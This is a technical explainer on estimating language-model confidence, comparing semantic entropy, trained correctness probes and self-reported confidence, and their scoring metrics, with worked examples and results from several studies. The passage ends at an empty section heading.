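# Semantic entropy, correctness classifiers and self-reported confidence as uncertainty estimates for language models

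## What are the three ways to estimate a language model's confidence, and how are they scored?

Uncertainty estimation gives each of a language model's answers a number that indicates how likely the answer is to be right. Language models write fluently whether or not their claims are true, so the wording of an answer does little to help a reader tell a correct one from an invented one. In the simplest use of such a number, described in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a system shows the answer if the number meets a threshold and otherwise replies that it does not know.

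Researchers estimate a language model's confidence in three main ways. They can sample several answers to one question and measure how far the answers differ in meaning, a quantity called semantic entropy. They can train a separate classifier to predict whether the model's answer is right. Or they can ask the model to state its confidence. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested signals of all three kinds on the same questions with five open models from the Qwen2.5 family. In their data, the raw stated confidence had almost no correlation with the other two signals (0.086 overall), so the choice of method matters a good deal. They observe that earlier studies often treat the three as interchangeable.

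### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the answer so far, and then picks one. The product of the picked tokens' probabilities is the probability of the whole answer in that exact wording. This product has two faults as a measure of confidence. Every factor is below 1, so longer answers tend to get lower probabilities even when they are no less likely to be correct. The model may also divide its probability between wordings of the same answer, such as "David Seville" and "It was David Seville", so each wording can have a low probability even when nearly all the probability is on that answer.

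A setting called temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. The model divides each token's raw score z by the temperature T, which makes the token's probability proportional to exp(z/T). When T is near 0, the model nearly always picks the highest-scoring token, so repeated runs give nearly identical answers. When T is 1, it samples from its unadjusted probabilities. Xia and colleagues generated the answer to be judged at a temperature of 0.1 and then sampled 20 more at 1, while Ghosh and colleagues sampled ten at 0.8. The spread among sampled answers therefore depends partly on the temperature chosen by the experimenter, and sometimes by the company that runs the model. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, could not set a temperature for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and had to use the provider's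 default.

A language model turns a question into token probabilities by passing it through a stack of layers (28 in the largest Qwen2.5 models that Ghosh and colleagues studied). Each layer represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. Anyone who runs an open model can read the hidden states, but a customer of a closed model usually gets only text, sometimes with token probabilities.

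### The three estimates on one question

The trivia dataset TriviaQA includes the question "Who was the man behind The Chipmunks?" The reference answer is David Seville, the stage name of the songwriter Ross Bagdasarian. Suppose a model answers "David Seville". The figures below are invented to illustrate the real procedures.

To compute semantic entropy, a researcher asks the model the same question ten more times. Seven answers name Seville or Bagdasarian in various wordings, two name Walt Disney and one names Chuck Jones. A second model groups the answers by meaning into three clusters of seven, two and one, which requires it to treat Seville and Bagdasarian as the same person. The entropy would be zero if all ten answers fell into one cluster, and it grows as they spread across more clusters. A simpler measure, sampling agreement, is the share of samples that match the answer being evaluated,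 here 0.7. Neither measure needs labelled data. The discrete version of semantic entropy counts samples instead of using token probabilities, so it needs only the text of the answers.

A correctness classifier is trained on many questions, the model's answers to them, and a judgment of whether each answer is correct. It learns to estimate from some input the probability that an answer is right, say 0.82 for the Chipmunks answer. Researchers call the classifier a probe when it is small and its input is the model's hidden states. What a probe predicts depends on its training labels. Ghosh and colleagues' probe predicts whether the sampled answers will disagree with one another more than is usual for that dataset, rather than whether the answer is wrong.

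Self-reported confidence needs only a prompt. The model can state its confidence along with its answer, as in "David Seville, 90%". Alternatively, a second prompt can present the question with the proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true. P(True) is the probability that the model assigns to the word "True". Measuring it this way requires token probabilities. Meyer and colleagues worked without them and had the model write the probability as a number instead.

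The access and cost figures below come from *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), a survey that includes its own experiments.

| Estimate | What it needs | Added cost per question | What the number describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Several samples; token probabilities except in the discrete version | One model run per sample | The question |
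| Sampling agreement | Several samples | One model run per sample | One answer |
| Correctness classifier | Marked answers for training; hidden states if it is a probe | Close to nothing once trained | The question or one answer, depending on the input |
| Self-reported confidence | A prompt; token probabilities for P(True) in its usual form | Little, or one more short run | Usually one answer |

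Xia and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about a question, which is the spread of replies the model might give, from confidence in one reply. If the model had shown the user "Walt Disney" instead, the semantic entropy would have been the same, because it is a property of the whole set of samples, but sampling agreement would have dropped from 0.7 to 0.2. Experimenters still test semantic entropy by how well it predicts whether a single chosen answer is correct, which works only to the extent that low spread goes with correct answers.

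The estimates also differ in timing. A prospective estimate is made before the model tries to answer. P(IK), short for "I know", is a trained prediction, from the question alone, that the model will answer correctly. P(True) is made afterwards, with a finished answer to inspect. The probe of Ghosh and colleagues is prospective because it reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, but an early version of their software kept recording while the model answered, so output tokens leaked into the data. Such a leak can make a probe seem to predict an answer when its input already contains part of that answer. They caught the error and wrote a test for it.

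None of the three numbers shows why the model is uncertain. Statisticians separate aleatoric uncertainty, which lies in the question or the world, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. For example, "the man behind The Chipmunks" might mean Bagdasarian or his son, who later took over the act. This uncertainty is aleatoric because more training can't settle which one the asker meant, though a clarifying question could. If a model guesses Walt Disney because the right name was rare in its training data, its uncertainty is epistemic, and more data or a search would help. Bayesian theory separates the two by comparing many plausible versions of a model. The average uncertainty within each version is aleatoric, and the disagreement between versions is epistemic. But a deployed language model is a single version, so, as Lin and colleagues point out, the epistemic term is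 zero and the calculation counts all uncertainty as aleatoric, even when it comes from missing knowledge.

### Ranking, calibration and rejection

If we assume for now that every answer has been reliably marked right or wrong, a confidence score can be good in two separate ways.

Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. If two right answers have scores of 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.2, the right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs (all but 0.6 and 0.7), so AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The two answers in a pair normally belong to different questions,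 so a score that tracked only how hard questions are would still do well above chance.

Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed rates. About 70% of the answers given 70% confidence should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the answers. The result depends on the number of bins. With ten equal bins, the four answers above each sit alone, with gaps of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, and ECE is 0.35. With two bins split at 0.5, ECE falls to 0.10, because the overconfident answer at 0.7 and the underconfident one at 0.6 partly cancel. Four answers are an extreme case, but Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins can also change which method scores best on real data. *When Words Fall Short*, a 2026 paper on confidence estimation,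 uses ten bins, while Ghosh and colleagues report results with both ten and fifteen.

A score can also have a low ECE and be no help in deciding which answers to check. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time has an ECE of 0, because all its answers fall into one bin where confidence equals accuracy. Its AUROC is only 0.5, because every right answer ties with every wrong one. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that some calibration methods trained on labelled data reached near-zero ECE by flattening their scores, and for that reason it does not highlight the best ECE in several of its comparisons.

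A confidence score can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated. On 99 TriviaQA questions, Meyer and colleagues found that DeepSeek Flash's P(True) averaged 0.776, while the model was right 90.9% of the time. The ECE was poor (0.133) and the AUROC strong (0.920), though the AUROC is a rough estimate because only nine answers were wrong. Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because a researcher with some marked answers can rescale the scores afterwards. Rescaling that keeps the scores in the same order leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can't fix a poor ranking. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so it needs a similar rescaling before its ECE is meaningful.

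The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better. The four answers give (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04) / 4 = 0.175. The score equals the calibration error, minus a term for separation called resolution, plus a constant set by overall accuracy. The model that always reports 90% confidence has no calibration error and no resolution, so it scores 0 − 0 + 0.09 = 0.09.

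Ghosh and colleagues used this breakdown on 842 questions for which they had all three signals. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than sampling agreement (0.037 against 0.070), but sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average accuracy of 28%, like a forecast that gives the same chance of rain every day.

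Accuracy after rejection, the measure closest to what a user would notice, is the accuracy of the answers that remain after the least confident ones are dropped. All four example answers together are 50% accurate. Dropping the answer at 0.2 raises accuracy to 67%. Dropping the one at 0.6 as well lowers it to 50%, because the wrong answer at 0.7 remains, and keeping only the answer at 0.9 gives 100%. The accuracy-rejection curve plots accuracy at every possible cut-off, and Xia and colleagues report the area under it alongside AUROC.

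### Marking answers, and what wrong marks do

Every measure above depends on the verdicts about which answers are correct. The simplest way to get them is to compare the model's answer with a reference string, but a strict match can reject correct answers. On the Chipmunks question, it rejects "Ross Bagdasarian" because the reference is "David Seville". Longer lists of accepted aliases help. Measures of word overlap are more lenient but need a cut-off for how much overlap is enough, and they can still miss an acronym or a paraphrase, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) notes. Many researchers now instead give a judge model the question, the reference and the proposed answer, and ask it to reply yes or no on whether the two answers mean the same thing.

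Meyer and colleagues checked by hand every answer that string matching had marked wrong. For DeepSeek Flash, this was 14 of 100 answers. Four were correct, including "Hazell" where the reference had "James Hazell", and a fifth was for a disputed question, which they removed. Their corrections raised measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek Flash and from 88% to 91.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. Such marking errors distort a study of confidence more than these changes in accuracy suggest, because a correct, highly confident answer that is marked wrong looks exactly like overconfidence.

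*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for how random marking errors affect AUROC. If each right-or-wrong verdict flips with probability p, the measured AUROC is the true AUROC times (1 − 2p), plus p. With 5% of verdicts flipped, a true AUROC of 0.90 is measured as 0.86. The formula is exact only when right and wrong answers are equally common. Marking errors do the most harm when strong models answer easy questions. If a model is right 90% of the time, for example, the same 5% of flipped verdicts lowers the measured AUROC from 0.90 to about 0.77, because nearly a third of the answers marked wrong are actually right.

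Random marking errors pull every method's score towards 0.5, but errors that correlate with a particular confidence score can change which method ranks first. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, found this happening with answer length. A common word-overlap measure marks long answers down, and confidence scores based on the probability of the whole string also fall with length, so the two agree for a reason unrelated to correctness. Counting the words or characters in an answer appeared competitive as an uncertainty method under overlap marking, but came last when judge models did the marking. Judge models also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers, which is a good reason to distrust older rankings based on word overlap.

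A judge may change its verdict when it is run again. Ielanskyi and colleagues estimate that with a single judge, the standard deviation of a method's measured performance can reach 0.04, as large as many of the gaps that papers report between methods. Using four varied judges roughly halves this standard deviation. The choice of marking rule can also make a method look better. Semantic entropy was among the three best methods in 12.5% of their question-answering comparisons under their reference marking, and in 33% when they chose the marking rule that most favored it.

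If a model judges its own answers, it may make the same mistakes in judging as in answering. Xia and colleagues used one model for both jobs. *When Words Fall Short* avoids this by using a judge from a different model family. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends testing the judge on answers that humans have marked, to measure how often it passes right answers and how often it fails wrong ones. In a small human check, *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that overlap measures and judges were both adequate for short factual answers, but that long answers were much harder to mark.

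## How is semantic entropy computed, and how well does it detect wrong answers?

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is the sum of −p ln p, measured in nats, and it is 0 when one outcome is certain. Researchers who applied it to language models before 2023 usually treated strings of text as the outcomes, so a model that could word one answer in many ways looked uncertain. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) treated meanings as the outcomes and called the result semantic entropy.

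Their example is the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 nats. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead of "Rome", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, although the model has put 90% of its probability on one city. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers gives 0.9 for Paris and 0.1 for London, so the entropy over meanings is 0.33.

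In symbols, let p(s | x) be the probability of the string s as an answer to the question x. Then the probability of a meaning c, and the semantic entropy of the question, are:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over all strings s that express c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over all meanings c

Nobody can compute these sums in full, because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. Kuhn and colleagues therefore sample M answers, cluster them by meaning, and estimate the entropy from these clusters.

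### Grouping answers by meaning

The procedure treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, a test called two-way entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" entail each other, so they go into the same cluster. "Queen Elizabeth II" entails "Queen Elizabeth", but "Queen Elizabeth" doesn't entail "Queen Elizabeth II" because there have been other Queen Elizabeths, so those two answers go into separate clusters. A single word like "Paris" entails nothing because it isn't a statement, so the procedure puts the question in front of each answer before comparing them.

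DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than the ones under test, makes the comparisons. Its developers had trained the version used here to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The first sampled answer starts a cluster. The algorithm compares each later answer, in both directions, with the first member of every existing cluster. If DeBERTa labels both directions as entailment, the answer joins that cluster. If no cluster fits, the answer starts a new one. Ten answers that all agree take nine comparisons, and ten that all differ take 45. Kuhn and colleagues checked DeBERTa's results against 300 hand-labelled answers from each of two datasets. It was right on 92.7% for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, a set of conversational questions about a supplied passage.

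Comparing only with a cluster's first member is safe if sameness of meaning is transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). DeBERTa's predictions sometimes break this rule, and then the clusters depend on the order of the answers. This seems to matter little for short answers. In *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026) sampled five short answers to each TriviaQA question and counted pairs that shared a cluster without entailing each other. They found an average of 0.006 such pairs per question for a Llama 2 model and 0.012 for a Falcon model.

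Liu (2025), in *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models*, removes the order dependence by comparing every pair of answers. His method treats each verdict as a noisy observation and uses spectral clustering to find groups in the whole network of verdicts. He proves that the error from misplaced answers shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of answers. However, this guarantee is for large n, and most users of semantic entropy have ten answers. Users must also specify the number of clusters or estimate it separately.

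### From clusters to a number

Discrete semantic entropy, the simplest estimate, uses each cluster's share of the samples as that cluster's probability. The ten answers about the Chipmunks fell into clusters of seven, two and one, so their entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.80 nats. The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had a different meaning.

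Unlike sampling agreement, semantic entropy depends on how the minority answers are distributed. If seven answers name Seville and the other three all name Walt Disney, the entropy is 0.61. If the other three name three different people, it is 0.94. Sampling agreement for the Seville answer is 0.7 in both cases.

When token probabilities are available, they can replace the counts, and here the published formulas differ. The 2023 paper estimates semantic entropy as

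SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) Σ ln p(C_i | x)

where |C| is the number of clusters found. This is a plain average over clusters, so a meaning that the model almost never produces has the same weight as its usual answer. On the second Paris case the formula gives (0.105 + 2.303) / 2 = 1.20, when the true entropy is 0.33. It also moves the wrong way. If the stray answer's probability falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the true entropy drops to 0.06 while the formula rises to 2.31.

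Kuhn and colleagues call the estimator unbiased. It would be if the average ran over samples, so that each cluster counted as often as it came up, and if the cluster probabilities were known exactly. With nine Paris answers and one London answer, an average over samples gives 0.33. The 2023 formula as printed is closer to a surprise score with a strong penalty for rare meanings. It can still rank questions usefully, because rare meanings turn up more often when a model is about to give a wrong answer.

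Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a study published in *Nature* by an overlapping group, changed the estimator to

SE(x) ≈ −Σ P(C_i | x) ln P(C_i | x)

where P(C_i | x) is the cluster's probability divided by the total for all the clusters found. Each cluster now counts in proportion to its probability, and the Paris case comes out at 0.33 as it should. Most later work uses this version or the discrete one.

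To offset the low probabilities of long answers, the 2024 study uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. An answer of ten tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a true probability of 0.35 but a length-adjusted value of 0.9. Two such answers in one cluster would add up to 1.8, which can't be a probability, so the study divides each cluster's value by the total for all clusters to make them sum to 1. Farquhar and colleagues concede that length adjustment has little theoretical justification. In the 2023 experiments it made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues found that the discrete version, which doesn't need length adjustment, performed about as well.

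### How many samples, and how random

An entropy estimated from a few samples tends to be too low, since the samples miss some of the meanings that the model could produce. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the true entropy is 0.69. Two samples are equally likely to agree, giving an estimate of 0, or disagree, giving 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35. With ten samples, the average rises to 0.64. A small sample can also show no uncertainty at all. If a model gives its most common answer 70% of the time, five samples will all be that answer in 17% of trials, and ten samples will in 3%.

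This bias grows with the number of possible meanings, so it narrows the entropy gap between questions the model answers consistently and questions it answers in many different ways. It can therefore affect AUROC, which a bias equal on every question would not. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* corrects for it by estimating how many meanings the model could produce, including the unsampled ones. The corrected entropy ranked first among explicit estimators of semantic entropy at detecting wrong answers, ahead of the version that uses token probabilities. *SENECA* (2026) corrects for small samples using the probability of outcomes not yet seen. It also notes that no unbiased estimator of discrete entropy exists in general, so every correction trades some bias for extra variance.

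The estimated number of meanings also did well on its own, beating many methods that were more complicated. Kuhn and colleagues had found some evidence of this in 2023. With ten samples per TriviaQA question, they found an average of 1.89 distinct meanings when the model's answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, against 0.83 for their semantic entropy. On CoQA, counting did much worse than semantic entropy (0.66 against 0.77).

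Ten became the usual number of samples because Kuhn and colleagues tried up to 20 on CoQA and saw no significant improvement beyond ten. Judging one answer therefore takes eleven runs of the target model, one for the answer and ten for the samples. The clustering uses DeBERTa, a small model, but can still be slow without a GPU. In the language-model experiments for *SENECA*, the clustering took about three days on an ordinary processor, while the language models ran for an estimated 30 to 35 GPU-hours.

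Raising the temperature makes the samples more varied but less accurate. In the 2023 experiments, a temperature of 0.5 gave the best AUROC on both datasets. At 1.5, many CoQA answers were nonsensical strings of words from the passage, and DeBERTa's accuracy at matching meanings fell to 61% on 100 hand-checked cases. Semantic entropy did worse at this temperature than length-adjusted entropy over strings.

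The *Nature* study sampled at a temperature of 1 and reported that the method was not particularly sensitive to such details. But it also restricted sampling to the 50 most likely tokens and, within those, to the most likely ones that together held 90% of the probability, which probably prevented most of the nonsense. The optimum of 0.5 was found with the OPT models of 2022, and there is no reason to expect it to hold for every later model.

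### The tests of 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues ran their main tests on the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, which answered about half of the TriviaQA questions correctly. On TriviaQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828, compared with 0.802 for length-adjusted entropy over strings. On CoQA, the figures were 0.767 and 0.753. These leads are modest and depend on grading answers by word overlap. The team checked this grading by hand on 200 answers per dataset and found it 96% accurate for TriviaQA and 89% for CoQA.

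The 2024 study was larger and focused on a narrower set of errors, which Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations. These are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For instance, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the incorrect G12D. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from consistent errors learned from training data, which semantic entropy cannot detect.

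The experiments covered six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five datasets of trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, real Google queries and arithmetic word problems. This gave 30 pairs of model and dataset, with 400 test questions per dataset. The models had to answer in one complete sentence, without the supporting passages that some datasets supply, because they made too few mistakes to study when given the passages. GPT-3.5 clustered the sampled answers. Each model also gave one answer per question at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 marked. Each uncertainty score was then evaluated on how well it predicted that mark.

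| Method | What the 2024 version did | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Ten samples, clustered by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | Showed the model its sampled answers and up to 20 worked examples, then asked if the main answer was true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Length-adjusted entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Probe | Logistic regression on the final hidden state, trained on marked answers | 0.687 |

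Semantic entropy also stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. It beat naive entropy by about 0.10, compared with less than 0.03 in the 2023 paper. Longer answers are a likely reason for the larger gap, since a full sentence can express one fact in many more ways than a two-word reply can.

GPT-4 marked every kind of error as wrong, including the consistent errors that semantic entropy can't detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard the 0.790 as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations. They also argue that confabulations must make up a large share of the mistakes, since the probe could in principle catch the consistent errors and still did worse. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the probe read only the last layer and was trained on only 400 marked questions per dataset, so it may have done worse for lack of data.

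When Farquhar and colleagues trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another, its scores dropped. Semantic entropy requires no training, so it avoids this problem. P(True) improved with model size, and the researchers expected that it might become more competitive in very capable models. The models in the study date from 2023, so the ranking may not hold for later ones.

### Longer texts: the biography test

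Whole paragraphs are hard to cluster because each contains many claims, and two paragraphs can agree on some and differ on others. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because a model writing a biography may turn to the subject's family in one run and their career in the next, and the resulting entropy reflects uncertainty about what to mention.

Farquhar and colleagues dealt with this by turning claims into questions. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere, and then split the texts into 150 factual claims, also using GPT-4. They checked the claims by hand and found 45 false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three times without seeing the claim. The team computed discrete semantic entropy over the three new answers plus the original claim,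 and averaged it over the six questions. They also loosened the entailment test, so that two answers matched if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. If more than half the answers to a question contained words such as "unknown", they set that question's entropy to the maximum.

The method had a higher AUROC than both a version of P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. It also gave better accuracy after rejection until 20% of the claims had been dropped, when P(True) did slightly better. It required 18 new answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole set. Most of the errors came from poorly aimed questions. The set had 45 false claims from a single model, so small differences between methods would mean little.

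From the weak result of the direct question, Farquhar and colleagues concluded that models have more information about what they don't know than earlier work on self-evaluation had suggested, and that sampling reveals this information where asking fails. The experiment supports the claim about sampling for GPT-4. It leaves open whether the spread of answers reflects anything specific to that model, because most models would give scattered answers about obscure biographical facts.

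### Partial similarity and embeddings

Clustering treats any two answers as either the same or different, so "Granny Smith" and "apple" count as no more alike than "house" and "apple". *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the clusters with degrees of similarity. The method runs the entailment classifier on each pair of answers in both directions, scoring 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction, and treats the scores as the strengths of links in a network. A function called a heat kernel then converts the network into a table of similarities by modelling how heat placed on one answer would spread to the others.

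The score is the von Neumann entropy of this table, which is the ordinary entropy of its eigenvalues after the table is scaled so that its diagonal sums to 1. For two equally weighted answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The score is 0.69 nats if the answers are unrelated (s = 0) and 0 if they are identical (s = 1). Clustering two such answers can give only these two values, but this score can fall between them, such as 0.33 at s = 0.8. Nikitin and colleagues proved that semantic entropy is a special case of their measure. The best version of their measure needs no token probabilities.

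Across 60 pairs of model and dataset, kernel language entropy won significantly more often than the alternatives. The gains were large for the biggest model, Llama 2 70B Chat, where the average AUROC over five datasets was 0.79 for kernel language entropy and 0.70 for semantic entropy. P(True) averaged 0.77 on the same model and beat semantic entropy on four of the five datasets, which conflicts with the *Nature* results for the same family of models.

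Later groups have not reproduced gains of that size. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues found kernel language entropy and semantic entropy within 0.014 of each other on every dataset for two Llama 2 models and one Falcon model. In *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues (2026) found that the kernel method did worse in eight of ten comparisons on Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B. Both groups told their models to answer as briefly as possible. Short answers such as names and numbers seldom agree only in part, so measuring degrees of similarity may have added little.

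Raveendran and colleagues also cluster the answers, but without an entailment classifier. Their method uses a sentence-embedding model to turn each question and answer into a vector, with similar meanings close together, and then groups the vectors. Each cluster is centred on an actual answer, so a user can see what the cluster represents. The method chooses the number of clusters by considering both how close the vectors are within each cluster and how far apart the clusters are. In tests with four older open models, it had the best or equal best AUROC in 15 of 20 settings.

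Most of the margins were tiny. On Falcon-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B, the average gain over semantic entropy was about 0.004, while the individual scores had standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04. The method also sets two of its thresholds to the values that give the best AUROC for each model and dataset. This requires marked answers, and not needing them is one of semantic entropy's main advantages. As described, the method always looks for at least two clusters unless the vectors are practically identical, so a model that words one correct answer in two ways still gets a score above zero.

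The table gives AUROCs on TriviaQA. Sampling, prompts and marking differ between the groups, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Tested by | Model | Semantic entropy | Kernel language entropy | The group's own later variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikitin and colleagues | Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.77 | 0.84 | |
| Nikitin and colleagues | Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.79 | 0.80 | |
| Raveendran and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0.784 | 0.775 | 0.801 (embedding) |
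| Raveendran and colleagues | Falcon 7B Instruct | 0.791 | 0.771 | 0.796 (embedding) |
| Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0.817 | 0.815 | 0.832 (evidential) |
| Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues | Falcon 40B Instruct | 0.786 | 0.791 | 0.804 (evidential) |

### Counting the answers that never came up

The evidential variant addresses a side effect of the 2024 formula, which divides by the total probability of the clusters found and so discards how much probability lay elsewhere. Kunitomo-Jacquin and colleagues illustrate this with a question about whose coronation William Walton wrote a march for. In one scenario, the sampled strings naming George VI have a combined probability of 0.5, and "queen elizabeth ii", "queen elizabeth" and "edward viii" have 0.1 each, for a total of 0.8. In the other, every probability is half as large and the total is 0.4. After division by the total,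 both have a semantic entropy of 1.07 nats, even though in the second scenario 60% of the model's probability is on answers that were not sampled. (Their table lists 2 bits, which is the entropy over the five strings before merging the two spellings of "George VI".)

Their remedy uses evidence theory, an extension of probability theory in which belief can be assigned to a set of possibilities without being divided among them. The method assigns the unseen 60% to the set of all possible meanings, and the vague answer "queen elizabeth" to a set of two, Elizabeth II and any other Elizabeth. It then splits each set's belief equally among its members and uses the entropy of the result as the score. In the first scenario there are five possibilities, including "anything else", so George VI gets 0.5 plus a fifth of the unseen 0.2, or 0.54. The scores are 1.27 nats for the first scenario and 1.52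 for the second.

With five samples per question, evidential semantic entropy beat each of seven other methods significantly more often than not across 40 model-dataset pairs. Its AUROC was typically 0.01 to 0.03 higher than that of semantic entropy. Among instruction-tuned models, which most people use, its advantage over kernel language entropy was not significant. Some of the benefit comes from the unseen probability alone. For Llama 2 7B, the unseen probability had an AUROC of 0.892 on arithmetic problems, better than either entropy, but for Falcon 40B Instruct on Google queries, its AUROC was only 0.673, compared with 0.727 for semantic entropy.

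The method needs token probabilities and suits only short answers. Any particular long answer is so improbable that the method assigns nearly all the probability to unseen answers, regardless of what the model knows. On short answers, it can indicate some uncertainty even when all the samples agree. Asked who created the fictional detective Sergeant Cuff, Falcon 40B Instruct answered Charles Dickens instead of Wilkie Collins. All its sampled answers had the same meaning, so semantic entropy was 0. A fifth of the probability was on unseen answers, and the evidential score was 0.47, compared with 0.28 for a question about albedo where all the samples gave the correct answer.

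## When does agreement between samples give the wrong signal?

Samples can agree on a wrong answer, as they did about Sergeant Cuff, and they can disagree even when every answer is correct. Both failures have several causes, and researchers have measured how often some of these causes occur.

### Errors that repeat

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call a model's wrong answer at temperature 0 a self-consistent error if 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all have the same meaning as that answer. They counted such errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on TriviaQA and on SciQ, a set of science questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

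The team then tested several detectors on three of these models and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, using two sets of answers per dataset. The errors were all inconsistent in one set and all self-consistent in the other, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers across the two sets. The table gives the range of AUROCs.

| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
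| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe, trained and tested on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

Tan and colleagues selected these errors because the samples agreed, so almost no right answer could have lower entropy, and semantic entropy was bound to fail. The drops for P(True) and the probe are more informative because neither method depends on agreement between samples.

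Some errors are repeated across samples because they come from the training data. TruthfulQA, for example, consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a misconception. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 on this dataset, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. The mean entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, so the samples nearly always agreed for both.

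A model can also be confidently wrong on a question it usually answers correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six runs. When they added a harmless preamble, such as a child's request for help with a school project, some of the answers became wrong. Between 10% and 40% of these wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), found 9% to 43%. These are shares of the errors on questions the model had previously answered correctly, not of all errors, and they depend on the threshold. When Simhi and colleagues measured certainty with semantic entropy, a Llama model's confident errors under two different preambles overlapped by 17% on TriviaQA, against 3% expected by chance, so the errors weren't random.

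Users need to know how often an answer is wrong when all the samples agree on it. Results in *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) imply that Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers were wrong 25% of the time on TriviaQA and 44% of the time on Chinese SimpleQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese. For a larger model from Baidu, the figures were 14% and 23%.

Researchers in this area don't yet agree on terms. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a confabulation as an answer that is wrong under every rewording of the question, which is nearly the opposite of what Farquhar and colleagues mean by the word.

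### Several right answers, and vague questions

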